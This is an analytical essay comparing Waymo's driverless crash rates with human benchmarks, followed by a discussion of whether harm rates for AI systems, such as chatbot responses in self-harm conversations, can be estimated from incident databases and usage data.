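Waymo's cars rarely hit the car ahead. Their advantage was much smaller when another driver hit them, which makes sense, since a car waiting at a light can do little about the driver behind. (Jang, who used recorded damage instead of narratives, also found that driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes.) The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

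### How closely the two sides match

In January 2024, specialists from universities, insurers and vehicle companies met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons properly. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) contains fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) based on that discussion. Four of the fifteen authors worked for Waymo and two for Cruise, so the companies under evaluation helped write the recommendations, though these are mostly ordinary good practice.

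The checklist requires researchers to address differences in crash reporting, to state the uncertainty of their results, and to err towards underestimating driverless cars' safety where they can't remove a bias. They must also say where the cars drove and whether a human was supervising, and must not apply their conclusions to other conditions. Addressing differences in exposure, such as different roads or hours, is only "recommended".

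The units must also match. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, while national statistics usually count crashes, most of which involve more than one vehicle. Waymo reports that the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compared that with the 1.9 would wrongly conclude that the fleet was nearly twice as dangerous.

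Teoh and colleagues use the right units. To make the human data comparable, they restrict it to crashes and miles from the same urban areas, years and types of road, but they don't fit a regression. A regression can adjust only for confounders that are recorded for everything it compares. In the Monash data, every crashed driver has a police form that gives the speed limit, whether or not the driver was hurt, but there is no such form for miles driven without a crash. The federal mileage figures are yearly totals for each urban area and class of road, with no breakdown by hour, weather or speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for those factors.

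The Waymo and human crashes still differ in where and when they happened. Of Waymo's crashes, 48 per cent were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where at least a fifth of the human crashes took place. Crashes at low speed tend to be milder, so this difference probably makes Waymo's injury figures look better. Its effect on the number of crashes is harder to guess, because slow streets are often crowded. Waymo also had more of its crashes in the dark, 41 per cent against 27. Without mileage by time of day, it is unclear whether its cars handle darkness worse or just drive in it more.

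The locations also match only roughly. During the study period, Waymo's San Francisco service ran more or less within the city, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Human crash rates are generally higher in dense areas, so the benchmark is probably too low for the city, and the estimated 35 per cent reduction too small.

Waymo tries to correct for this in its own comparison by dividing each area into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the number of miles Waymo drove there. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, excluding freeways. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious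 or fatal injury (three crashes instead of 58).

How much the choice of benchmark matters becomes clear when the two studies are put side by side. These are their human rates for injury crashes, per million miles:

| City | IIHS study | IIHS rate, if police miss 32% of injury crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

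Waymo raises its benchmark to account for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, that correction explains nearly all of the difference between the studies. In San Francisco it explains little, and Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS study's. Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference, though Teoh and colleagues also mention a suspicious jump in the official San Francisco mileage for 2024. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in that city is 76 per cent in the IIHS study and 90 per cent in Waymo's.

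The extra miles settle some questions that the IIHS data left open. Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, against an expected 93. Rear-end crashes, in which the Waymo car is hit from behind, have fallen by only 48 per cent and now account for nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo has an interest in the result because it is reporting on its own safety, but it takes its crash counts from the federal reports and publishes the report numbers and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its serious-injury figure deserves the most caution, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report says so, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The category has only three crashes, so a few missing reports would change the rate noticeably, though it would take dozens to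 bring the rate close to that of human drivers.

### Empty cars and tow trucks

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has no one inside who can get hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with someone inside.

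Jang estimated how much of the apparent safety advantage comes from empty seats. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones, a difference of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only crashes of driverless cars with people in them, the share with an injury rose to 44 per cent and the difference shrank to 21.8 points. Empty seats therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity. The correction isn't perfect, because cars carrying passengers may travel on different routes and at different hours than cars that are repositioning.

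Jang's figure measures how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash. In its defence, Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag fires are down by 82 per cent, the same as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. If a city wants to know how many people get hurt, a crash with nobody inside is better than one with a family inside. But empty trips also add traffic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. If the same was true in the IIHS study, Waymo had about 2.6 crashes for every million miles it drove with a passenger. That is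 still below the human rate of 4.06, but the advantage falls from 68 per cent to about 37 per cent. Human taxis and ride-hail cars also drive empty, so they would be the fairest comparison for some purposes, but Waymo says no public data allow that comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

Another problem is that a tow is a less reliable sign of a serious crash for robotaxis than for other cars. Researchers often use tows to identify serious crashes because people don't usually have a car towed if they can drive it home. But robotaxi companies have cars towed after minor crashes too, because a light knock can disable a sensor and leave the car unable to continue by itself. In the federal reports, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Damage can't explain this difference, because the driverless car is usually standing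 still when the other vehicle hits it.

A study that counts any tow as serious will therefore include many minor crashes involving driverless cars but few involving human drivers. When Jang did this, reversing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the driverless group had no reversing crashes, and its share of sideswipes between cars going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it. Scanlon and colleagues had warned about this bias in the checklist, and the IIHS researchers avoided the worst of it by considering why each car was towed.

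### Why a record of no deaths settled little

None of the Level 4 cars in the IIHS study had a fatal crash. It is tempting to see this as the strongest result of all, but the number of miles was too small for it to mean much. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, that rate gives

50 million × 22 / 1 billion = 1.1 expected fatal involvements

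With 1.1 fatal crashes expected, the chance of seeing none is about one in three, so a fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver could easily have had none. Ruling out a fatal crash rate that high with 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. At that distance, three would be expected and the chance of seeing none would be 5 per cent.

Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, twice that distance. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same mileage. A total of none or one would be significantly lower, while two would narrowly miss statistical significance. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. It says it still has too few miles for a significant result and includes deaths in the category of serious injuries or worse.

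Scanlon and colleagues caution against applying the 82 per cent reduction in injuries to deaths, because minor and severe crashes have partly different causes. A robotaxi doesn't drink or speed, which should prevent many deaths, but a speeding driver can still cause a fatal crash by hitting an unoccupied robotaxi at a red light.

### Comparisons that avoid police reports or mileage

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on crashes being reported to the police. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims data from Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. According to a summary reprinted by Human Progress, Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 78, and two injury claims, where they would have had 26,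 reductions of 88 and 92 per cent.

The study also included a comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment than the average car on the road. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so the result isn't mainly an effect of comparing new cars with old ones. The IIHS study doesn't rule out that possibility.

Liability claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, because someone who runs into a stationary Waymo will normally have no claim against it. But they are a poor measure of how many crashes the cars were in. The injury result also rests on two claims, both still open when the study appeared. With so few claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 per cent. Swiss Re and Waymo did the study together, and insurers' data are much harder for outsiders to get than police records.

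Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Both findings held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. But these shares don't measure how often the cars crash. A company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers would get the same result as Waymo if its mix of crash types were the same.

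*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) used a third design. According to Jang, it compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, matched on the conditions in which they happened. An accident was less likely with the automated vehicles in most of the matched scenarios, but it was 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

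The dusk figure comes from matching crashes, which doesn't account for how much each kind of car drives at dusk. Suppose robotaxis do 15 per cent of their driving at dusk and private cars do 5 per cent. Dusk crashes will then make up roughly three times as large a share of the robotaxis' total, even if both drive equally well at that hour. The sample also mixes driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance, where a human is still in charge. Engineers can use a result like this to choose which conditions to investigate, but not to estimate the risk per mile in those conditions. It also doesn't contradict Jang's finding on turns, which covers only driverless cars and one kind of turn.

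### New reporting rules since June 2025

An amended version of the Standing General Order took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have to report property damage only above a minimum similar to the one police use, which should remove many of the trivial incidents that the IIHS researchers had to exclude by hand. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reporting by companies and private drivers still isn't equal, because companies have stronger reasons to report every qualifying crash and their cars' exposed sensors are so expensive that a small knock can exceed the threshold.

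The change also creates a break in the raw counts. Filings could fall after June 2025 even if the cars haven't improved, much as the count of serious injuries in New South Wales fell when the state changed its definition of a hospital admission. Crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment should be less affected, since companies had to report them both before and after the change. Waymo bases its main comparisons on these crashes. The amendment also made another kind of matching harder by dropping the postcode from the form, but NHTSA restored it in September 2025.

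Waymo says the RAVE checklist is becoming an international standard. That would give researchers a common method, but not the missing data. Teoh and colleagues consider their approach unsustainable because three people can't keep reading every narrative as the fleets grow. Jang's language model is faster, but its answer changed in about 18 per cent of tests that altered only irrelevant details, such as the company's name.

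The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and record whether software or a person was driving just before impact. They also want every company to report its mileage each month by location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. As of July 2026, no federal rule required these mileage reports, and outsiders could check the crash rate of only one large driverless fleet, whose owner had disclosed its mileage voluntarily.

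## The case for estimating AI harms the same way

Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because Waymo publishes its mileage. Few other AI companies publish anything comparable, but people still count AI incidents. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

That is a rise of 55 per cent, but growth in use or reporting could explain it as easily as growth in the harm rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that each explanation calls for a different policy. Even sceptics of incident data accept that counts alone don't measure risk, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues about the federal crash filings.

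Supporters of estimating harm rates agree that most of AI has no equivalent of the mileage figure, but argue that a rough estimate of use is often enough. If the reporting probability stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, the 55 per cent rise in recorded incidents means that the harm rate rose only if use grew by less than 55 per cent. An analyst who thinks that use tripled, but allows that it may only have doubled, can still conclude that the rate fell. Someone who looked only at the incident count, which is exact, would probably conclude that the rate rose.

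Supporters of this approach also argue that people will draw conclusions from incident counts whether or not anyone corrects the counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. A post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Public health agencies face the same pressure in an epidemic, when governments have to act before case counts are complete. The agencies adjust for what they can and publish an estimate that states its uncertainty.

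### From a question to a trajectory

The most developed version of this approach is the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Abraham's. It starts with a question that specifies four things: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm, in countable form) and a timeframe. The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure. Writing them down stops the analyst from dividing the harms of one kind of system by the number of users of another.

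The analyst then estimates the total harm (H) and the total exposure (E) in each of two periods, and grades the evidence:

- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source gives the figure directly, as crash filings do.
- **Tier 2:** the analyst combines several partial sources.
- **Tier 3:** experts suggest a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** the analyst abstains, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

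The weaker of the two grades, for harm or for exposure, sets the confidence in the result.

Incident databases mostly provide what should be a lower bound on the true number of harms. A language model checks whether each entry is relevant to the question and estimates how many harms it covers, so an entry about 8,000 wrongful bans can count as 8,000 harms.

Dividing H by E gives the harm rate. The framework classifies the result by the direction of the rate and the direction of exposure:

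| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted measures |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating: monitor closely | Receding: continue the current strategy |

If the analyst can't establish both directions, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding because it shows where data are missing.

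The estimates are uncertain, so a simulation works out how firmly they support each result. The analyst gives each of the four totals (harm and exposure in both periods) an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between half the estimate and twice the estimate. The program repeatedly draws random values for all four totals from log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and calculates for each draw:

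change in exposure = ln(E₂ / E₁)

change in harm rate = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)

A change of less than 0.05 (about 5 per cent) in either direction counts as flat, and any draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable.

The program then penalises uncertainty about direction. It scores each trend by the difference between the share of draws in which it rises and the share in which it falls. A trend that rises in 51 per cent of draws and falls in 49 per cent scores 0.02, while one that rises in every draw scores 1. The program multiplies the two scores to get the total weight that the four trajectories can share, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable".

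### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues demonstrate the framework on conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compare 2024 with 2025.

They found no source that answers this directly, so they built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps.

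First, they estimated the number of weekly chatbot users in the US. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18 per cent of them were in the US. Dividing the number of US ChatGPT users by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.

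They then estimated how many of these users had relevant conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every chatbot gives about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025, assuming each of those users has one a week.

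Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly. They assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September (after the release of GPT-5) and 8 per cent from October (after an update). They applied the same percentages to other companies' chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
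|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Undesired responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 44 per cent lower |

(The paper prints the change in the rate as 3/1.7, but the answer it gives, 0.55, is the inverse of that fraction.)

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the result is "mitigating". On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew because far more people were using them. Someone who saw only the number of undesired responses would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

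For the simulation, Mengesha and colleagues used uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these factors in their formulas, exposure rises in practically every draw, while the harm rate falls in about 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The difference between those two shares, 68 per cent, is the weight the trajectories can divide among them. The published weights are 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 9.8 per cent for escalating and 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable.

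The factors are rough judgements, and the weights depend heavily on them. With a factor of 3 for harm instead of 2, the weight on mitigating would drop to about 39 per cent and the weight on unclassifiable would rise to about 49 per cent.

### How much the self-harm estimate can bear

The 2024 rate of 0.60 is an assumption. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied 4 million conversations by 60 per cent to get the harm, so dividing the harm by 4 million returns the same 60 per cent. The number of users affects the 2025 rate only by giving more weight to the busier months. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test percentages.

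Those percentages come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw out bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million undesired responses are probably much too high. The trend could still be right if failures in ordinary conversations fell in the same proportion as failures in the tests.

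There is some evidence that they did for the most recent improvement. A drop from 20 per cent to 8 per cent is a 60 per cent reduction, and OpenAI estimates a 65 per cent reduction in real traffic. Two other self-harm tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show smaller reductions of about 45 per cent between the August and October models.

The evidence for the whole improvement since 2024 is weaker. A drop from 60 per cent to 8 per cent is a fall of 87 per cent, but clinicians who compared responses to difficult self-harm conversations found that the October model gave only 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the older model to which the 60 per cent applies. With the clinicians' figure, the 2025 rate would be about 20 to 30 per cent below the 2024 rate, instead of 44 per cent, and the simulation would put more than half of the weight on "unclassifiable".

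Another weakness, which Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, is that they use one company's figures for all chatbots. ChatGPT's share of use shrank over the period. If every other chatbot had stayed at 60 per cent, the overall rate for 2025 would be between 0.40 and 0.44.

Unlike the Monash researchers, they also don't adjust for confounders. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, who are drawn to "character" platforms designed to agree with their users. The estimate takes its failure rate from a test, so it would stay the same if more teenagers moved to riskier platforms.

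The choice of outcome also matters, because most undesired responses may have no lasting effect. Incident records of deaths and injuries show no sign of improvement. The AI Incident Database has two relevant cases involving individual people in 2024 and six in 2025. After duplicates and general stories are removed, the OECD's monitor has one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. Exposure tripled, so recorded cases per conversation stayed the same or rose. These numbers are far too small to establish a trend, and growing press interest may explain the increase.

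The incident data are weak evidence even for a lower bound. For 2025, the language model estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in the AI Incident Database, almost all of them from two entries that describe general patterns. One of these entries concerns an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so it isn't independent of the main estimate.

Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. Under the framework's assumptions, undesired responses reached more than 600,000 in July and then fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. A regulator reading the result at the end of the year would see that total harm was up by two-thirds, although harm had been falling for months.

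### An index of incidents against usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to give insurers an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, and covers 2023 to 2025. It compares two indices. Each index averages several series, which are set to 1 in 2023 where the data go back that far.

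The incident index has four components:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures, which cover notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own moderation actions, and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's disclosures, which cover banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits involving these systems, of which 173 were filed in the three years

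The usage index combines the number of Google Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, total tokens (fragments of text or other data) processed by models, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80 per cent.

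To check the result, Trout and colleagues left out one or two components at a time. With any one component left out, the ratio still fell by between 69 and 89 per cent. With two left out, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations. In the remaining combination, the incident index contains only the two companies' disclosures and rises 146-fold, which the report attributes partly to missing data for 2023.

The direction of the change is fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on the choice of numerator and denominator. Dividing incidents in the AI Incident Database by business spending gives a fall of 91 per cent, because incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. The only comparison within a single company gives a fall of about 12 per cent, because OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold.

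The incident index also mixes harms that happened, misuse that a company stopped, and allegations in court. Trout and colleagues list biases in both directions. Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, which makes the trend look worse than it is. The AI Incident Database probably misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which makes the trend look better. In the usage data, reasoning models inflate the token count because they process many more tokens for each answer, and Google's figures include the AI it builds into every search.

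The possible fall in reporting is the most serious of these problems. If the database caught half as large a share of incidents in 2025 as in 2023, its ratio would halve even if the systems had not improved. Trout and colleagues accept that three yearly figures can't establish a statistically significant trend, and conclude only that usage is growing much faster than incidents.

Even a real fall in incidents per use wouldn't necessarily make AI cheaper to insure. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are getting larger, from a refund policy an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Their ratio gives a lawsuit over a death the same weight as any other lawsuit.

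### Why supporters prefer trends to levels

Supporters of this approach, who don't claim to know how many people AI harms, put more trust in changes over time because a bias that stays the same cancels out when two years are compared. If a database records one in 100 harms in both years, both totals are 100 times too low, but the ratio between them is right.

That works only if the database keeps recording one in 100, and the framework's own example of driverless cars shows how easily that share can change. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 incidents with injury or property damage in the federal crash filings for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles, and the simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 per cent. But some of the fall probably comes from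 the narrower reporting rules of June 2025, which the simulation doesn't account for.

Abraham and colleagues try to adjust for changes in reporting with a regression, which brings them closer to the crash researchers' method. In simplified form, their model for deepfake incidents is:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + constant + b × public attention

The exposure term has no coefficient of its own, so the model predicts twice as many incidents when exposure doubles. Google searches for "deepfake" stand in for public attention, and b is the effect of attention on the count. More incidents than the model predicts suggest a change in the underlying risk. But people also search more when there is more harm, so the adjustment may remove part of a real increase.

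They also checked how well news-based records follow real events. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision, so its records are much fuller than the press's. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of reported collisions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When they used each record to sort the months into phases such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", the two records agreed 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

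Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model isn't enough on its own, and that experts should interpret its output using what they know about the technology. When they tried this, they used the incident reports to work out when the robotaxi company Cruise started and stopped operating in California. They concede that this shows changes in how much companies were driving, not in how dangerous the cars were.

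Mengesha and colleagues concede several limitations. "Mitigating" can describe a harm that is large and growing, so they want readers to see the underlying totals as well as the label. They have no formal method for choosing the uncertainty factors. Three of their five worked examples (cyberattacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams) were unclassifiable. They also say that researchers need surveys and company data instead of incident reports to study harms that are very common or very private. Their self-harm estimate already depends on such data. The incident records gave a floor of about 10,000 harms for 2025, while the estimate was 4 million.

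## The case against reading harm rates from incident records

Some critics would accept a harm rate if the data behind it met certain conditions, which AI incident data mostly don't. Others think incident records exist to teach people how systems fail, and that a collection can do this well even if it is useless for statistics.

### When accurate data support the wrong claim

Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a record can be accurate about the events it was set up to collect and still be no basis for comparing systems.

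California's disengagement reports, for example, can mislead even though they include mileage. Under the state's earlier rules, companies testing self-driving cars had to report how far they drove and how often the automation disengaged, typically because a human driver took over. Dividing miles by disengagements gives a rate for each company, but the state's motor vehicle department says the figures don't compare companies' safety. Each company chose its own cars and routes, and the reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

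Lin and colleagues describe four mismatches between data like these and the claims people base on them. They take their examples from driving and mention only briefly that medicine, robotics and AI agents have the same problems. For an example from medicine, suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write the doctor's notes.

A *construct mismatch* is a difference between what a record counts and what people care about. A cautious test driver who takes over early will cause many disengagements and perhaps prevent some crashes. The hospital might count how often doctors correct each scribe's notes, but a scribe with few corrections could be very accurate, or its users might never read the notes.

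An *exposure mismatch* arises when the analyst has no measure of use, or one that doesn't fit the question. Waymo's crash rate roughly doubles if the analyst counts only miles driven with a passenger, and the two rates are suited to different questions. An AI scribe that mostly handles short appointments would look better when measured by errors per appointment, but might not when measured by errors per minute of speech.

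A *domain mismatch* occurs when a claim covers conditions that the data don't. Waymo's record on city streets is weak evidence of how its cars would perform on icy rural roads. If one scribe is used in dermatology and the other in psychiatry, their error rates reflect the two specialties as well as the software. Regression can adjust for specialty if both scribes have been used in both, but it can't supply data on conditions in which one of them has never been used.

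The last is a *capture mismatch*, where some failures are more likely than others to reach the record. A robotaxi company whose cars send it data will learn of more crashes than a car maker that waits for customers to complain. A scribe with a button for reporting errors will collect more error reports than one without. Wei and Heim noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that not all developers of AI models gave users a way to report harm.

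### The evaluation contract

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, which states the assumptions that must hold before anyone uses operational data as evidence for a particular claim. The analyst starts with the decision the claim will inform and works out what evidence that decision requires, rather than starting with whatever data exist.

The contract has five terms because it splits the fourth mismatch into how the data arose and who controls them. The table applies these terms to the IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers and to Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of how often chatbots respond badly to people who talk about self-harm.

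| Term of the contract | Waymo and human drivers | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome represent the claim? | Mostly: police-reportable crashes | Partly: bad answers, many of which may do no lasting harm |
| What is the exposure? | Miles driven | Conversations, inferred from user numbers |
| Which conditions does the claim cover? | The same urban areas and years, without freeways | All US chatbots, though the failure rates come from ChatGPT |
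| How did the data arise? | Company crash filings and police records | OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations |
| Who controls the data, and who did the analysis? | Waymo supplied the mileage; insurers' researchers did the analysis | OpenAI supplied the key figures; outside researchers did the analysis |

The Waymo comparison does fairly well on all five terms. The chatbot estimate is weakest on the fourth, and more accurate user counts would not fix that.

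The contract sets no threshold for an acceptable estimate, so two analysts could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether the chatbot estimate is good enough to use. Lin and colleagues call the contract conceptual and leave open how far it applies outside driving. They also stress that monitoring data are valuable for finding and fixing faults, even if they are a flawed basis for comparison.

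Their most practical advice is to plan the evaluation before releasing the system, since information about its use may be impossible to recover later. If nobody recorded how many teenagers used a companion chatbot in 2024, an analyst can't calculate the harm rate for teenagers that year, however good the later records are.

### The company holds the exposure data

The company that runs an AI system is often best able to calculate its harm rate, because it usually knows how much people use the system and has the logs that show what went wrong. But it is often also the least independent party, because it benefits from a good safety record and may define the events, pick the comparison group and decide which figures to release.

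Lin and colleagues would let companies take part in evaluations, because in many cases a rigorous evaluation is impossible without them. They recommend openness about data and methods, outside audits, independent replication, and controlled access to data that a company can't publish.

This works reasonably well for Waymo, partly because a crash often leaves evidence with other people, such as the police, the other driver and an insurer. A private conversation with a chatbot may leave none, so outsiders have no similar evidence to check the OpenAI figures behind the self-harm estimate.

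Companies also have a legal reason to keep such data private. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that records the harms its product causes may be creating documents that people suing it can obtain. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might well make products safer, but it would give outsiders no new data for calculating rates.

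### Incident records as a way to learn

McGregor began work on the database in 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and had no shared record to learn from. Paeth and colleagues describe its goal as making similar incidents less likely. The database doesn't have to be representative to do that. One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and a developer can often fix the cause without knowing the failure rate.

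The model for incident reporting is aviation, where pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but less than 20 per cent of submitted reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Such a selective collection can't be used to calculate an accident rate, but aviation has separate accident and traffic statistics for that. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a publication about the system, says there is "no substitute for knowing why a system failed" and describes incident reports as a complement to statistical data.

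Learning from incidents and measuring harm can even require opposite kinds of reporting. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm. These near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone is injured, so a good safety manager wants more of them reported. If the manager succeeded, an analyst who measured danger by the number of reports would conclude that the hospital was getting worse.

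Wei and Heim also explain that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. They therefore suggest separate systems for the two goals. Publishing harm rates for each company could also discourage reporting, since the company that reported most openly would look the most dangerous. Even confidential reporting doesn't guarantee cooperation. When US rail regulators copied the aviation system, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part.

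Developers can learn much less from the AI Incident Database than from the aviation systems it was modelled on. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 of its incidents and accept that it falls short of its original mission, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. They contrast this with the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian, from which one researcher identified 24 sources of risk. He had official investigators' reports to work from, but most AI incidents have no investigator. The database's editors have tried to supply the missing detail by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one.

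Richards and colleagues still drew lessons from incident records, mostly about institutions. Incidents often drew few or no formal responses when a large technology company had both built and run the system, while deepfakes by unknown makers produced the strongest demand for new laws. For technical lessons, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that an independent agency investigate serious AI incidents, as boards do for transport accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes new reporting rules as somewhat promising, citing a draft of the EU's code of practice that would have companies give authorities the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

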